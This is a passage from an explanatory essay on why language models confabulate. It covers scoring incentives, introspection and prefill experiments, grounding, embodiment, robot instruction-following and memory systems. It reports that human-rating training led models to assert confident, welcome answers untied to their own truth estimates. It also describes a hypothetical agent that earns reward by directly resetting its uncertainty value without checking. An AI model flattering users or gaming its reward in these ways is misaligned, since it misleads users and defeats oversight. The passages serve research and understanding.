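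OpenAI's published figures show how much the scoring matters. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, its model o4-mini got 24% right, got 75% wrong and declined 1%. A newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right, got 26% wrong and declined 52%. Ordinary scoring puts the older model slightly ahead. With *t* = 0.5, where a mistake loses 1 point, the older model scores 24 − 75 = −51 per hundred questions and the newer one scores 22 − 26 = −4. Per hundred questions, the newer model gave only 2 fewer correct answers but 49 fewer wrong ones, so it must have been able to tell many of its guesses from what it knew.

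Iacoboni says models lack an intrinsic reason to avoid overconfident errors. A penalty for such errors is an external substitute, but it can't help a model that has no signal of uncertainty to respond to.

### Missing knowledge and unused knowledge

When asked for Kalai's birthday, the model probably has nothing to recall. But when asked Ackermann and Emanuilov's question about Galileo's influence on Aristotle, a model can describe that influence even though it can also give both men's dates. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) separate such cases by repeating a question with different wording, instructions and amounts of randomness. If any version gets the right answer, the model had the knowledge but failed to use it, and they call the error a semantic illusion. The name comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on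 the ark, which many people answer with "two" although they know that it was Noah. If no version gets the right answer and the model never expresses doubt, they call the error a confabulation.

They use "confabulation" for errors that persist however anyone asks the question. In the semantic entropy paper, which Yarin Gal also co-wrote, the word has almost the opposite meaning, an error that changes from one attempt to the next. Both kinds of error can count as confabulation under the broader definition of a statement made without adequate basis.

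Researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, two fairly small open models, on trivia and other factual questions. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions and 36% were confabulations. Another version of the instructions also allowed the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. With that version, confabulations fell to 4% of the errors and expressions of uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%, while semantic illusions hardly changed, at 64%.

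So when the models lacked the knowledge and were allowed to say so, they usually admitted it at least once. This fits the default refusal that Anthropic found. Permission did little for the more common problem, where a model could produce the right answer but didn't. The figures cover only questions the models got wrong, so they don't show how often permission made a model decline a question it could have answered.

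Existing remedies show a similar split. The methods that used a model's uncertainty and caught an error corrected about 30% of semantic illusions and 4% of confabulations. Methods that supply outside information corrected about 20% of confabulations. Kim and colleagues also found that the detectors gave their highest scores to answers in which the model had already admitted doubt. Once models could say "I don't know", the detectors missed half of the remaining confabulations. Signals from inside the model caught these better than any signal in its wording.

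The test may overstate how much the models know. It counts a single right answer as knowledge, and a model that tries often enough will sometimes guess right. With a 5% chance of a lucky guess on each of 30 independent attempts, a model would have about a 79% chance (1 − 0.95³⁰) of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model tends to repeat itself, but the typical question in this group was answered correctly in only about one phrasing in six or eight, so some of what looks like unused knowledge is probably lucky guessing.

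### Words put into a model's mouth

These studies concern whether a model knows something, but developers can also test a version of reality monitoring with prefill, the text they write into a model's turn. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind. He prefilled the reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", then asked whether the model had meant to say it or it was an accident. The models typically said it was an accident.

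A model could reach that verdict just by rereading the conversation and seeing that "bread" doesn't fit. To test whether it also consulted its earlier activity, Lindsey used concept injection with 50 pairs of sentences and words. He added the activation pattern for the inserted word, such as "bread", while the model was processing the sentence, before the word appeared. Claude Opus 4.1 then often accepted the word as its own. Adding the same pattern after the word, while the model was reading his question about it, didn't have this effect, and neither did adding the pattern for an unrelated word beforehand. The verdict therefore depended partly on what the model had been representing before the word appeared, much as a person might answer by asking herself what she had been about to say.

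This resembles the comparison in self-touch, but without muscle or skin. The model's earlier activity is the prediction, and the inserted word is the sensation. The same limit applies, because the comparison concerns who produced a word and not whether the word is true. A man can likewise be right that a voice is his own when it is reading out the wrong date for Waterloo.

When the trick worked, the model also made up a reason why "bread" had come to mind. The volunteers who received the wrong photograph did the same.

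G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, followed this up with Llama 3.1 70B. They asked it to think of a food and explain what makes it interesting, sometimes began its answer with "Haggis is", and then had it report whether someone else had written the opening. For the five topics where the model reliably detected short inserted openings, the probability that it reported an insertion was between 0.56 and 0.99. They then replaced the model's stored activity for the question with its activity for a question that asked about haggis directly. The probability dropped below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth. The text was unchanged, so the model must have been comparing the answer with a stored intention.

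The researchers also found a separate, less deliberate sign. Models are much more certain of the next word when they continue their own text than when they continue another model's, and this difference appears only after the training that makes them assistants. It doesn't affect the model's stated verdict, since the researchers could change the verdict without changing the activity that tracks surprise. A model's reaction to someone else's words can therefore differ from its report on them.

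The ability extends to stronger models, but it has mixed causes. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that leading models notice inserted or edited text more often than chance would allow, in realistic settings as well as artificial ones. Sometimes they rely on superficial cues such as style, formatting or whether the task went well. People use such cues too, as someone does who spots a forged letter from its spelling, but a careful forger can remove them. (Keeping track of sources over a long conversation is a separate skill.)

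### Detecting an injected concept

In his best-known experiment, Lindsey told the model that he might inject a thought and asked whether it noticed one. With the best strength and place for the injection, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic's strongest models of mid-2025, noticed it and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials. Lindsey counted only replies that reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so the model couldn't have inferred the injection from its own words. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the standard Claude models claimed to notice one. Injecting concepts also didn't make the model say yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no.

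Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable, with a failure rate of 80%. In one odd failure, after an injection of "ocean", the model replied that it noticed nothing and added that the ocean remained calm. Lindsey also warns that colourful details in the successful replies, such as the claim that a thought felt intrusive, may be confabulated.

Other researchers have repeated the basic result in open models.

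- Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two very large models. Depending on where they injected, one model reported an injection in 4% to 54% of its coherent replies and the other in 4% to 32%. Neither did so in trials without one.
- Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected a concept early in a conversation and removed it before asking. Their model, with 32 billion weights, gave "yes" a probability of only 0.3%. After it had read a document explaining how such detection might work, the figure was 39.9%, compared with 0.8% when they had injected nothing.
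- *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) found that three smaller models could say which of ten positions in a text had received an injection more often than the 10% expected from guessing.

The models are much worse at naming the concept. When one of Lederman and Mahowald's models named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. Wrong names also tended to come earlier in a reply than right ones. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual and then invent an account of it, which is close to Nisbett and Wilson's view of people. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found more specific information inside their model. Choosing from nine concepts, it identified "programming" nearly every time and "death" 89% of the time, but it never identified "cats" or "bread".

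Critics doubt that this is introspection. *Introspection or entropy?*, a forum post on tests of 14 open models, argues that injections make models less sure of any yes-or-no answer. A model that would have confidently said no moves towards yes, even if the question is whether the Earth is flat. The author also injected one concept and asked about another. The models leaned towards yes about as much as when the concepts matched, which they shouldn't have done if they were reading the concept from their own activity. Averaged over all 14 models, injections shifted answers to the introspective question no more than answers to the factual ones, although a few models showed large differences in one direction or the other.

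Lederman and Mahowald's checks partly support this worry. In 29% of coherent replies at one setting, their model said it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% it agreed that it detected Donald Trump injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections in itself more often than it made either of these claims, so a tendency to say yes can't explain all of its reports at that setting. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) also describes a test in which a model detected injections better than chance without having to answer yes or no.

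In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that in the original design, "someone changed my activations" and "something here is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials, so a right answer doesn't show which of them the model detected. They added trials in which they changed only the text, telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Two models that had passed the original test often reported injections in these trials too. When asked whether the text, the activations or neither had been changed, the models couldn't reliably tell.

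This is a good objection to the claim that models have a special faculty for inspecting themselves. Singh and colleagues don't claim to have shown that models lack one, and they tested open models because nobody outside Anthropic can run the experiment on the Claude models Lindsey used. To show introspection, they would require evidence that a model represents its own states as states, for example that it represents having guessed an answer. Healthy people may not always meet that standard either.

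The dispute matters less for telling knowledge from invention than it seems to. When a model confabulates in the ordinary way, nothing has been injected and its activity may be entirely normal, so a model could be excellent at detecting injections and still fail to detect that it was guessing a birthday. The features for familiar names can help a model decline a question about Michael Batkin even if they don't amount to self-inspection.

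### Whether the ability is borrowed

Models without a body or lasting memory can separate some of what they know from what they would have to invent, so neither is necessary for at least a limited form of this ability. But the models do it unreliably, and they often fail to act on a useful signal they have.

A defender of the bodily view can answer that models get this ability from people with bodies. Those people wrote the text that models learn from, and they had already looked, touched and corrected their mistakes. People also labelled the statements for the probes and rated the answers in training.

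This is partly right, because a model's sense of what is true can be only as good as the evidence that somebody collected. A model trained only on books from before 1880 would presumably treat the ether as real, and its probe score would reflect that. Physicists gave up the ether after they built instruments and got unexpected results, which they couldn't have got by rereading the old books. But nearly everyone who now disbelieves in the ether also relies on evidence that others collected, having read about the experiments or heard about them from a teacher.

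The argument works much less well for the boundary of a model's own knowledge, because there the model relies on facts about itself that it couldn't have copied from anyone. Nobody wrote down which names Claude 3.5 Haiku would recognise, because that depended on how often each name appeared in its training text and how well the training worked. The people who wrote that text had bodies, but none of them could have told the model that it knew about Jordan and not Batkin. Nor could they have told it whether it meant to say "bread".

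So the borrowing argument gives better support to the historical claim that reliable text would not exist without people who had bodies than to a claim about what a system needs once that text exists. Whether a model's words refer to anything is a separate question, and a model whose words referred to nothing could still mark its guesses correctly.

### Whether models care about the truth

Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater raise a different objection in "ChatGPT is bullshit" (2024). They take the word from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who said that a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true, unlike a liar, who pays attention to the truth in order to hide it. They argue that a system built to produce likely text is indifferent to truth in this way, whatever one thinks about its intentions. They object to both "hallucination" and "confabulation" because the words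 suggest that something has gone wrong only when the output is false, while in their view the model is doing the same thing when it happens to be right.

Models carry signals that track truth and familiarity, but a model with these signals could still be bullshitting if they don't affect what it says. A bullshitter may know the truth. For example, an estate agent may praise a damp flat even though he has seen the mould.

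Truth sometimes does affect what a model says. Claude 3.5 Haiku could produce a fluent guess about which sport Batkin plays, but a signal about its own knowledge stops it, and it declines to answer. A system wholly indifferent to truth would not need such a mechanism. Developers also train models partly on whether their answers are correct, so the claim that models only produce likely text describes the first stage of training better than the finished product. The charge of indifference to truth fits better when a model plays Darwin, or when it answers the question about Galileo and Aristotle without using the dates it could have given.

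*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measures how closely a model's claims are related to its own estimates of what is true. The score is 1 minus the strength of the correlation between the probability a model internally gives a statement and whether it asserts that statement. A model scores near 0 if its claims follow its estimates, or if it reliably asserts the opposite, because lying also requires keeping track of the truth. It scores near 1 if its claims are unrelated to its estimates. Training on human ratings raised the score considerably, although the models still had their estimates. They had learned to give the confident, welcome answers that people reward, much as Kalai's models learned to guess because tests reward it.

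Indifference measured this way varies by degree and depends on what the training rewarded. Hicks, Humphries and Slater could fairly say that a model trained to be accurate still doesn't care about accuracy, just as a thermostat doesn't care about warmth. They may be right, but someone deciding whether to believe an answer needs the model's claims to follow its evidence, which is possible whether or not the model cares.

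## What senses and bodies add to models

A statement can be false only if it is about something. If a cloud happens to form the word "Paris", it makes no claim about the city. Some philosophers and linguists think a language model's words are similar, with meaning only for the people who read them. On that view, a model that names the wrong protein as a drug's target hasn't confabulated, because it hasn't claimed anything. Whether a model can confabulate therefore depends on whether its words have semantic grounding, which many people think requires senses or a body. Engineers can now give models versions of both, so researchers can also study whether models that see or act make up less.

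### Words defined by other words

In "The Symbol Grounding Problem" (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked readers to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each entry would lead only to more characters, never to an actual horse or river. Harnad wanted to know how a computer's symbols could have meaning that isn't "parasitic on the meanings in our heads" (quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding*, 2024).

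Harnad proposed connecting some of the symbols to the senses. Someone who knows from experience what horses and stripes look like can then learn "zebra" from a definition. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) similarly argues that a reader can escape the circle of definitions after learning enough of the defining words by some other means. So even on Harnad's view, many words could get their meaning through other words.

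Harnad had in mind programs that followed explicit rules. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, made a similar argument about language models with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and answers the castaways itself. It handles small talk well, but Bender and Koller expect it to fail if a castaway asks how to build a coconut catapult, because it has never come across a coconut. They conclude that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning.

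The prediction about the catapult has held up poorly. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) points out that language models often give plausible answers to such questions. But a plausible answer doesn't show that the octopus means anything by "coconut", and the word may still refer to a coconut only for the castaway.

### Reference without senses

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models can refer to things without having senses, and that adding senses wouldn't be enough to make them refer. If engineers link a model's internal pattern for "dog" to a stored picture of a dog, they have connected one set of numbers to another, and they still have to explain why the picture is about dogs.

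They also imagine brain implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth. A model that learned to continue these recordings would learn much more about the world than a language model does, including rich connections between words, sights and movements. But it would still be predicting the next item in data that people had produced, so its contact with the world would be just as indirect.

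Their account draws on philosophical theories of how brain states come to be about things. On this view, an internal state represents something only if it carries information about that thing through a causal link and the system has acquired the function of tracking it, through evolution or learning. Without such a function, the state could not be wrong. For example, evolution selected certain cells in the visual system because they detect edges, so a cell that fires when there is no edge misrepresents the scene.

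A language model is causally linked to the world through the people who wrote its training text. People often rely on indirect links too. Hardly anyone who talks about enriched uranium has seen any, and most heard about it from others who hadn't either, yet they are all talking about uranium. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to the training in which people rate a model's answers, partly for truthfulness, as something that could give the model the job of stating facts correctly. If it has, a false statement is a failure by the model's own standard and not just by the reader's.

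This second step is the weaker one because raters reward what they believe. If they all think the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, they will train the model to say so, and we could equally describe the model's job as agreeing with raters. This is less of a problem when training uses something other than opinion, such as software that runs a program the model has written and checks whether it works.

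*Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (Chalmers, 2024) asks more generally whether a mind without senses could think at all. In the eleventh century, the philosopher Avicenna imagined a man created in mid-air with his eyes covered and his limbs apart, who can't feel his own body but still knows that he exists. Chalmers imagines a "pure thinker" that has never had any senses or even mental images. It seems conceivable that such a being could prove that there are infinitely many primes. Chalmers holds that whatever is conceivable is possible unless something rules it out, and he finds nothing in current theories of concepts, bodies or action that rules out a pure thinker.

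A pure thinker would know very little about its surroundings. It could find a mistake in a proof, but it could mostly only speculate about what else exists. It couldn't fully grasp redness, and arguably couldn't think about Barack Obama in particular, because nothing would connect it to him. If it received sentences such as "Obama is from Hawaii", it could pick up the name as people do from newspapers and learn history from what others told it, though its grasp of "red" would remain partial.

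Chalmers doesn't claim that any existing language model thinks, and he calls his arguments far from conclusive. Being able to conceive of something is weak evidence that it is possible. But anyone who says that thought requires senses also needs an argument, and pointing out that humans have both isn't enough.

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what is gained by showing that models can refer to things if this isn't evidence that they understand. It matters for confabulation because a model can be wrong about something only if it can refer to it, just as C could be wrong about his brother only because he was referring to him.

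### What text leaves out

Even if a model's words refer to things, text may convey some of those things badly. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tried to measure which ones. They took ratings of about 4,442 English words from two surveys, one of 829 people and one of 3,500, and had four models rate the same words. The ratings covered qualities such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, as well as bodily experience, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it or through movements of the torso. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned from text, and GPT-4 and Gemini had also learned from images.

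The models agreed with people most closely on the questions that weren't about the body. For example, the correlation between GPT-4's ratings of pleasantness and people's average ratings was 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. Xu and colleagues then tested whether each model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another on each question.

| Subject of the questions | Cases where the model showed no sign of agreeing less than people did |
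|---|---|
| Emotion, size, ease of picturing and similar | 16 of 28 |
| The senses | 4 of 24 |
| Movement | 2 of 20 |

GPT-4 accounted for all six successes on the senses and movement. For sight and touch, its ratings were closer to an individual's than two people's ratings usually were to each other. Individuals' ratings vary a lot, so a model that has learned the typical answer can agree with each person better than people agree with each other. The result doesn't mean that GPT-4 knows more about touch than people do.

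Learning from images seems to have helped. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most on questions closely related to sight, such as how easy something is to picture. How closely a question was related to sight explained 70% of the variation in improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and 26% from PaLM to Gemini. But the models in each pair differed in other ways, and the companies haven't published the details. Xu and colleagues also mention that DeepSeek-V3, a later model, performs about as well as GPT-4. DeepSeek-V3 learned from text alone, so images may have contributed less to GPT-4's lead than the comparison suggests.

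The models also answered a slightly different question from people. People reported how much they experienced things through the body. When asked the same question, the models kept replying that they didn't have a body, so the researchers asked them how much human beings experience things that way. The models were therefore estimating what people would report.

Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, found a much larger difference with an open-ended question. They gave 21 models 293 abstract nouns and asked them to list four things that each noun brought to mind. Another model sorted the answers into four categories: sensation and movement, feelings and inner states, social life, and word association alone. A person asked about art might mention a painting or a feeling of awe. The models mentioned feelings much less often than people did and gave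 many more words that often appear alongside the noun.

Chlapanis and colleagues estimate that the mix of categories for each noun would correlate at about 0.97 between two groups of people. The best model reached only 0.37 with people. Larger models did no better, and the models resembled one another much more than they resembled people. In a second experiment with different words, the correlation was 0.33 for the best models and 0.91 for people.

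The gap was far smaller when the researchers asked about specific features. Models rated 751 nouns on 14 scales, including colour, emotion and morality, and the best reached 0.76 against an estimated 0.89 for people. Larger models did better here. So the models had much of the information but didn't use it unless asked. In the first experiment, people responded to German words and the models to English translations, which may account for a little of the gap. A list of associations can't be false, so the study doesn't show that models make more things up.

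It isn't clear how much people need their senses to understand words either. Trott's *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 1)* separates the claim that people re-create sights and movements as they read from the stronger claim that they couldn't understand without doing so. The evidence for the weaker claim is good. After reading that a man hammered a nail into a wall, people are quicker to confirm that the sentence mentioned a nail if they see a picture of a horizontal one. Evidence for the stronger claim is patchier. In one experiment, people who kept tapping their hands had more trouble remembering words for arm actions, and people who kept tapping their feet had more trouble with words for leg actions. This suggests that the brain's movement areas help people remember such words, but the experiment didn't test whether people understood them.

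### What people born blind know about colour

People born blind learn about colour largely from what others say, so they can be compared with a model that has only text. In "Knowledge of Animal Appearance Among Sighted and Blind Adults" (2019), Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and a colleague asked 20 people who had been blind from birth to sort and compare animals by size, shape, texture and colour. They agreed substantially with sighted people on size, shape and texture, but not on colour. If blind people learned about appearance by remembering descriptions, they would be expected to do well on colour, because sighted people found it the easiest feature to put into words. The blind participants seemed instead to infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived.

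A later study by Kim, Bedny and colleagues, "Shared Understanding of Color Among Sighted and Blind Adults" (2021), found that blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow. But both groups judged that two bananas or two stop signs are more likely to share a colour than two cars, and gave similar reasons. The blind participants did not know some individual facts about colour but understood why things have the colours they do.

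A blind person who infers an animal's colour from its habitat is making a reasonable guess. She will be wrong only if the animal is an exception or if she forgets that she was guessing. Sight would let her check the colour, but blindness from birth isn't known to make people confabulate, so lacking a sense seems to be a different problem from failing to notice what one doesn't know. Blind people also have touch, hearing and a body, as Xu and colleagues point out, so studying them can't show what someone with only language would understand.

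### Models that read images

A model that takes in images can still report what is usual instead of what the image shows. In "Vision Language Models are Biased" (2025), An Vo and colleagues showed leading models pictures of familiar things with a detail changed, such as an Adidas-style logo with four stripes instead of three. Across seven kinds of picture, the models counted correctly only 17% of the time on average, and they often gave the usual number. Accuracy rose by 21 percentage points when the researchers removed the background, so familiar surroundings seem to have made the models more likely to give the usual number.

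Marta makes a similar mistake when she remembers eating porridge on a morning decades ago, though she ate toast. The model, however, made its mistake while the fourth stripe was in its input.

Yifan Li and colleagues found a related problem in "Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models" (2023). They asked models whether certain objects appeared in photographs. Several models answered yes far too often when the object was absent, especially if it was a common object or one that usually appears alongside something in the picture. Newer models do much better on this test, but Vo and colleagues' results suggest that models still tend to favor their expectations when an image conflicts with them. As the monitoring view would predict, a model that has an image still has to weigh it against those expectations.

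Learning from images might also make a model more accurate about subjects unrelated to images, though Chalmers notes that GPT-4 scored about the same on most standard exams with and without image training. He thinks this is to be expected of a powerful model, since a detailed enough description of an image can give a text-only model the same information. However, exams measure what a model knows more than how often it makes things up.

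In "Sight Beyond Text" (2023), Haoqin Tu and colleagues came closer to measuring invention by testing models on written questions that invite common misconceptions. Training with images improved the scores, and a small Llama 2 model trained this way beat the version that Meta had refined with over a million human judgements. The researchers attributed the gain to the quality of the written instructions that came with the images, rather than to the images themselves.

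### Instructions about missing objects

Some confabulations are easy to spot in a robot, because a robot that acts on one goes to the wrong place or closes its hand on nothing. Many robots now run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. These models' training is mostly passive, and Pezzulo and colleagues note that any real-world practice is usually late and brief. So a model with a robot arm has nothing like a child's history of reaching for things and missing.

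One useful test is to give a model an instruction that names an absent object and see whether it notices. Trishna Chakraborty and colleagues tried this in "HEAL" (2025) with 12 language models that planned actions in two simulated environments. Given a task that didn't fit the scene, a model might send the robot to look for a refrigerator that didn't exist. In the most extreme case, such instructions produced 40 times as many hallucinations as ordinary ones. None of the models handled the mismatches reliably.

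*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) tested models that control a simulated robot arm. Some that succeeded on more than 90% of the standard tasks dropped to 0% when researchers varied the objects, starting positions, instructions and surroundings. The models still carried out the grasping movement when an unrelated item replaced the target or the instruction was gibberish, so they had apparently memorised what to do in each scene.

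These models resemble the retired psychiatrist, who never found her patients and learned nothing from it. The simulated arm could have detected that the object was wrong, but nothing in its training had made detecting it matter.

In "Do What?" (2025), Wen-Han Hsieh and colleagues trained a robot model on matched examples of possible and impossible instructions so that it would learn to say when something was missing and suggest an alternative. They report that it was about 98% better than comparison models at detecting impossible instructions and about 51% better at responding to them. It learned this from examples that people had prepared, not from reaching for absent objects. All these robot results date from 2025 and come largely from simulations, so they may overstate the problem in newer machines.

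### Recognising a person from dots

Kadambi and colleagues use a different kind of failure to argue that models lack something bodily. In a point-light display, about a dozen dots mark the main joints of a human body on a dark background. People immediately recognise the figure as human, and they can often tell what it is doing when the dots move. Gemini 2.0 described one such image as a constellation. Later models recognised the body, but GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro all failed when the image was rotated by 20 degrees. The researchers attribute people's skill to their experience of moving their own bodies.

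There is little evidence for this. Kadambi and colleagues show only a few example images, although they also cite a larger test with moving dots on which models did much worse than people. Models may fail on tilted figures simply because most of the people in their training images are upright. Kadambi and colleagues themselves say that even newborns, who have had very little practice at moving, can recognise a body in moving-dot displays.

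Studies of people with unusual bodies give mixed evidence on whether understanding other people's movements requires bodily experience. Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza (2016) found that people born with missing or severely shortened arms could understand and predict others' arm movements about as well as anyone else. Simone Bosbach and colleagues (2005) showed films of people lifting boxes to Ian Waterman, who lost touch and position sense below his neck, and to another person with similar nerve damage. Both could judge how heavy a box was, but they were poor at telling whether the lifter had expected a different weight. Bodily experience may therefore help people read fine details of what others do without being necessary for recognising a moving body.

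The dots also test perception. A model that calls them a constellation has made a mistake, but the test doesn't show whether the model could tell it was guessing.

### Giving a model needs

Kadambi and colleagues want to give models internal variables, such as energy, heat stress and arousal, that change over time and affect what the model does next. They propose simulated worlds in which an agent has to find food or rest before its reserves run out, even if this interrupts its assigned task. In other worlds, one agent's condition would affect another's, and researchers would test whether the agents helped each other. They cite an experiment in which simulated agents helped each other only when their internal states were linked. They also cite small studies in which neural networks became more efficient and better at classifying images when they also had to predict their own internal activity.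 They say nobody has yet built internal embodiment in the biological sense into a model of this kind.

A variable that tracks need doesn't measure uncertainty, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a household robot is 80% sure that a cup is in the kitchen. A wasted trip uses 10 units of battery charge and asking someone uses 1. Going without asking would waste an average of 0.2 × 10 = 2 units, so the robot should ask. If it were 95% sure, the expected waste would be 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 units, and it should go. The battery determines how much a mistake matters, but not how likely the mistake is. With these numbers, a robot that is 95% sure of everything will never ask, however much it needs to save power.

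A need can even discourage checking. If the only person to ask is upstairs, asking might use 3 units, and the robot that is 80% sure would do better to act without asking. People who are tired or hungry skip checks for much the same reason.

Designers could treat the uncertainty value as a need. In homeostatic agents, they set a target for each variable and reward the agent for bringing the variable closer to it. If the target for uncertainty is 10 and the current value is 60, a robot that looks in the kitchen and lowers the value to 20 earns a reward of 40. But if the robot can change the value directly, it can set the value to 10 and earn 50 without looking. Cheating is harder with hunger, because a person's energy reserves keep shrinking whatever the person believes about them.

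A stored uncertainty value could serve some of the functions of a bodily need, but only if it changes in response to evidence and the system can't alter it directly. It also has to affect behaviour even when another goal competes with it, so that the model can't ignore it.

### Acting or only watching

The best way to test whether acting in the world makes a system more truthful would be to let one system act while an identical one passively receives the same experience. Richard Held and Alan Hein used this design with kittens in "Movement-Produced Stimulation in the Development of Visually Guided Behavior" (1963). They raised ten pairs mostly in the dark. For a few hours a day, one kitten in each pair walked around inside a striped drum while harnessed to a beam, which carried the other kitten around in a small basket. Both saw much the same things. The kittens that walked learned to put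 out their paws as a surface approached and to avoid a steep drop, but those that rode in the basket learned to do so only after moving about freely for a while.

Researchers could test whether acting reduces confabulation by making two copies of a language model and letting one choose its actions in a real or simulated house. The other would train on recordings of those actions and their results. Both would then answer questions about objects that might or might not be in the house and about unrelated subjects. They could also answer "I don't know." If the copy that had acted made up fewer answers, the difference would have to come from acting rather than from the extra data.

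None of these experiments on models makes that comparison. GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in far more than its access to images, and Hsieh and colleagues changed the examples their robot learned from, not whether it could act. *ChatVLA* (2025) reports that training on robot data can even make a model worse at answering questions about images, by overwriting connections between images and words that it had already learned.

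## What lasting memory and outside records add to models

A person who finds a drawer empty can remember that the next day. When a language model finds a mistake during a conversation, that information is available later only if software stores it. Engineers call several ways of storing it "memory", but these differ in whether anyone can later tell where a claim came from.

| Kind of memory | What it holds | How long it lasts | Does it record where a claim came from? |
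|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation transcript | The messages in the context window | Until the conversation ends or outgrows the window | It shows who wrote each message, but not whether the writer was guessing |
| Stored notes | Short statements that a model extracted from earlier conversations | Until software changes or deletes them | Only if the designers make room for a source and the model fills it in correctly |
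| Retrieved documents | Web pages, files or database entries | As long as the document exists | Usually, though the document may be wrong |
| Changed weights | Whatever training left behind | Until further training | No |

Weights are the hardest of these to inspect. Chen, Niu and colleagues point out in *HaluMem* (2025) that nobody can simply look up, correct or delete a single fact in a model's weights. If a user asks where the model learned something in training, the model has to generate a source the same way it generated the claim. The transcript looks much more promising because it already marks who wrote what.

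### Remembering who supplied a word

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested whether models can keep track of which words they were given and which they generated, using a task that psychologists designed for people. In half the trials, the model received a pair of words, such as "bread" and "butter", and had to copy the second. In the other half, it received only the first word and had to generate the second. It also rated how closely the words were related. Then it had to identify whether the second word had been given or generated, and rate its confidence in that answer.

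The researchers arranged the conversation in three ways:

- **All at once.** The model did everything for one pair in a single reply.
- **Step by step.** It did the same tasks for one pair over four turns.
- **After a delay.** It worked through 10 or 20 pairs first, and only then had to say where each second word had come from.

In the two arrangements without a delay, all six models identified their own words every time. This was easy because the user had visibly supplied only one word. The models did less well on words the user had supplied. Llama 3.3 70B got 94% of these right in the all-at-once arrangement and 100% in the step-by-step one, but the smallest model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, got only 48% right in the step-by-step arrangement.

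Copying errors caused only some of these mistakes. When Gemma 3 12B did everything at once, it miscopied 63% of the supplied words, which made their sources hard to identify. When it worked step by step, it miscopied only 10%, but it still got the source right for just over half of the words it had copied correctly.

After a delay, the models correctly identified 47.6% of their own words and 66.4% of the supplied ones. The average, 57%, is only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The models scored higher on supplied words largely because they tended to call everything supplied. A model that answered "supplied" three times out of four, regardless of the evidence, would get 75% of supplied words right and 25% of its own. One version of Gemma 3 27B, when it got no feedback, called all of its own words supplied in 376 of 400 runs.

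In half the runs, the models received feedback after each answer on whether it was correct. With feedback, the share of their own words that they identified correctly rose from 38.5% to 56.7%, while the share for supplied words fell from 76.3% to 56.5%. The average hardly changed, so feedback mostly removed their tendency to answer "supplied" and did not make them better at telling the sources apart.

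The models differed widely, which the average doesn't show. Psychologists use a number called *d*′ to measure how well someone separates two sources, apart from any preference for one answer. Guessing gives a *d*′ of 0, and a model with a *d*′ of 2 and no such preference would be right about 84% of the time. Without feedback, most models were near 0, but Llama 3.3 70B reached 2.0 with 10 pairs and 1.6 with 20. Feedback raised its score for 10 pairs to 2.3, but it then tended to be more confident when it was wrong than when it was right. Gemma 3 12B fell to −0.95 with feedback, so it tended to give the opposite of the correct answer. It must have had some information about the source to be wrong so consistently. Feedback also made the models miscopy more words.

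Garrison and colleagues found that people who do similar tasks also tend to mistake words they thought of for words they were shown. Ranjan and colleagues report that people usually do much better than these models did after a delay, but worse than the models did without one.

If the whole conversation was still in the context window, the models had a complete record of who wrote each word and used it poorly. But the researchers left the window at the software's default length, so some early words may have dropped out in the longer conversations. The models date from late 2024 and early 2025 and weren't the strongest available in 2026. Leading models notice text that someone else has inserted into their replies more often than chance, so they might do better on this task too.

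### When an assistant takes notes

Notes stored from a conversation outlast it but often lose its markers. A memory system typically uses a model to pick out facts about the user after each session, updates them when something changes, and retrieves them when they seem relevant. Chen and colleagues tested several such systems on long conversations with 20 simulated users.

One of their tests is close to reality monitoring. In it, the assistant sometimes says something false about the user, who doesn't confirm it. In one example, the assistant says that the user's friends Linda and Mark supported her, and she replies by thanking Linda and Joseph. The system should have stored Joseph, but it stored Mark.

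| System | Facts stored of those it should have stored | Unconfirmed remarks ignored | Changes recorded correctly | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memobase | 15% | 81% | 5% | 35% |
| Supermemory | 42% | 52% | 16% | 54% |
| Mem0 | 43% | 57% | 26% | 53% |
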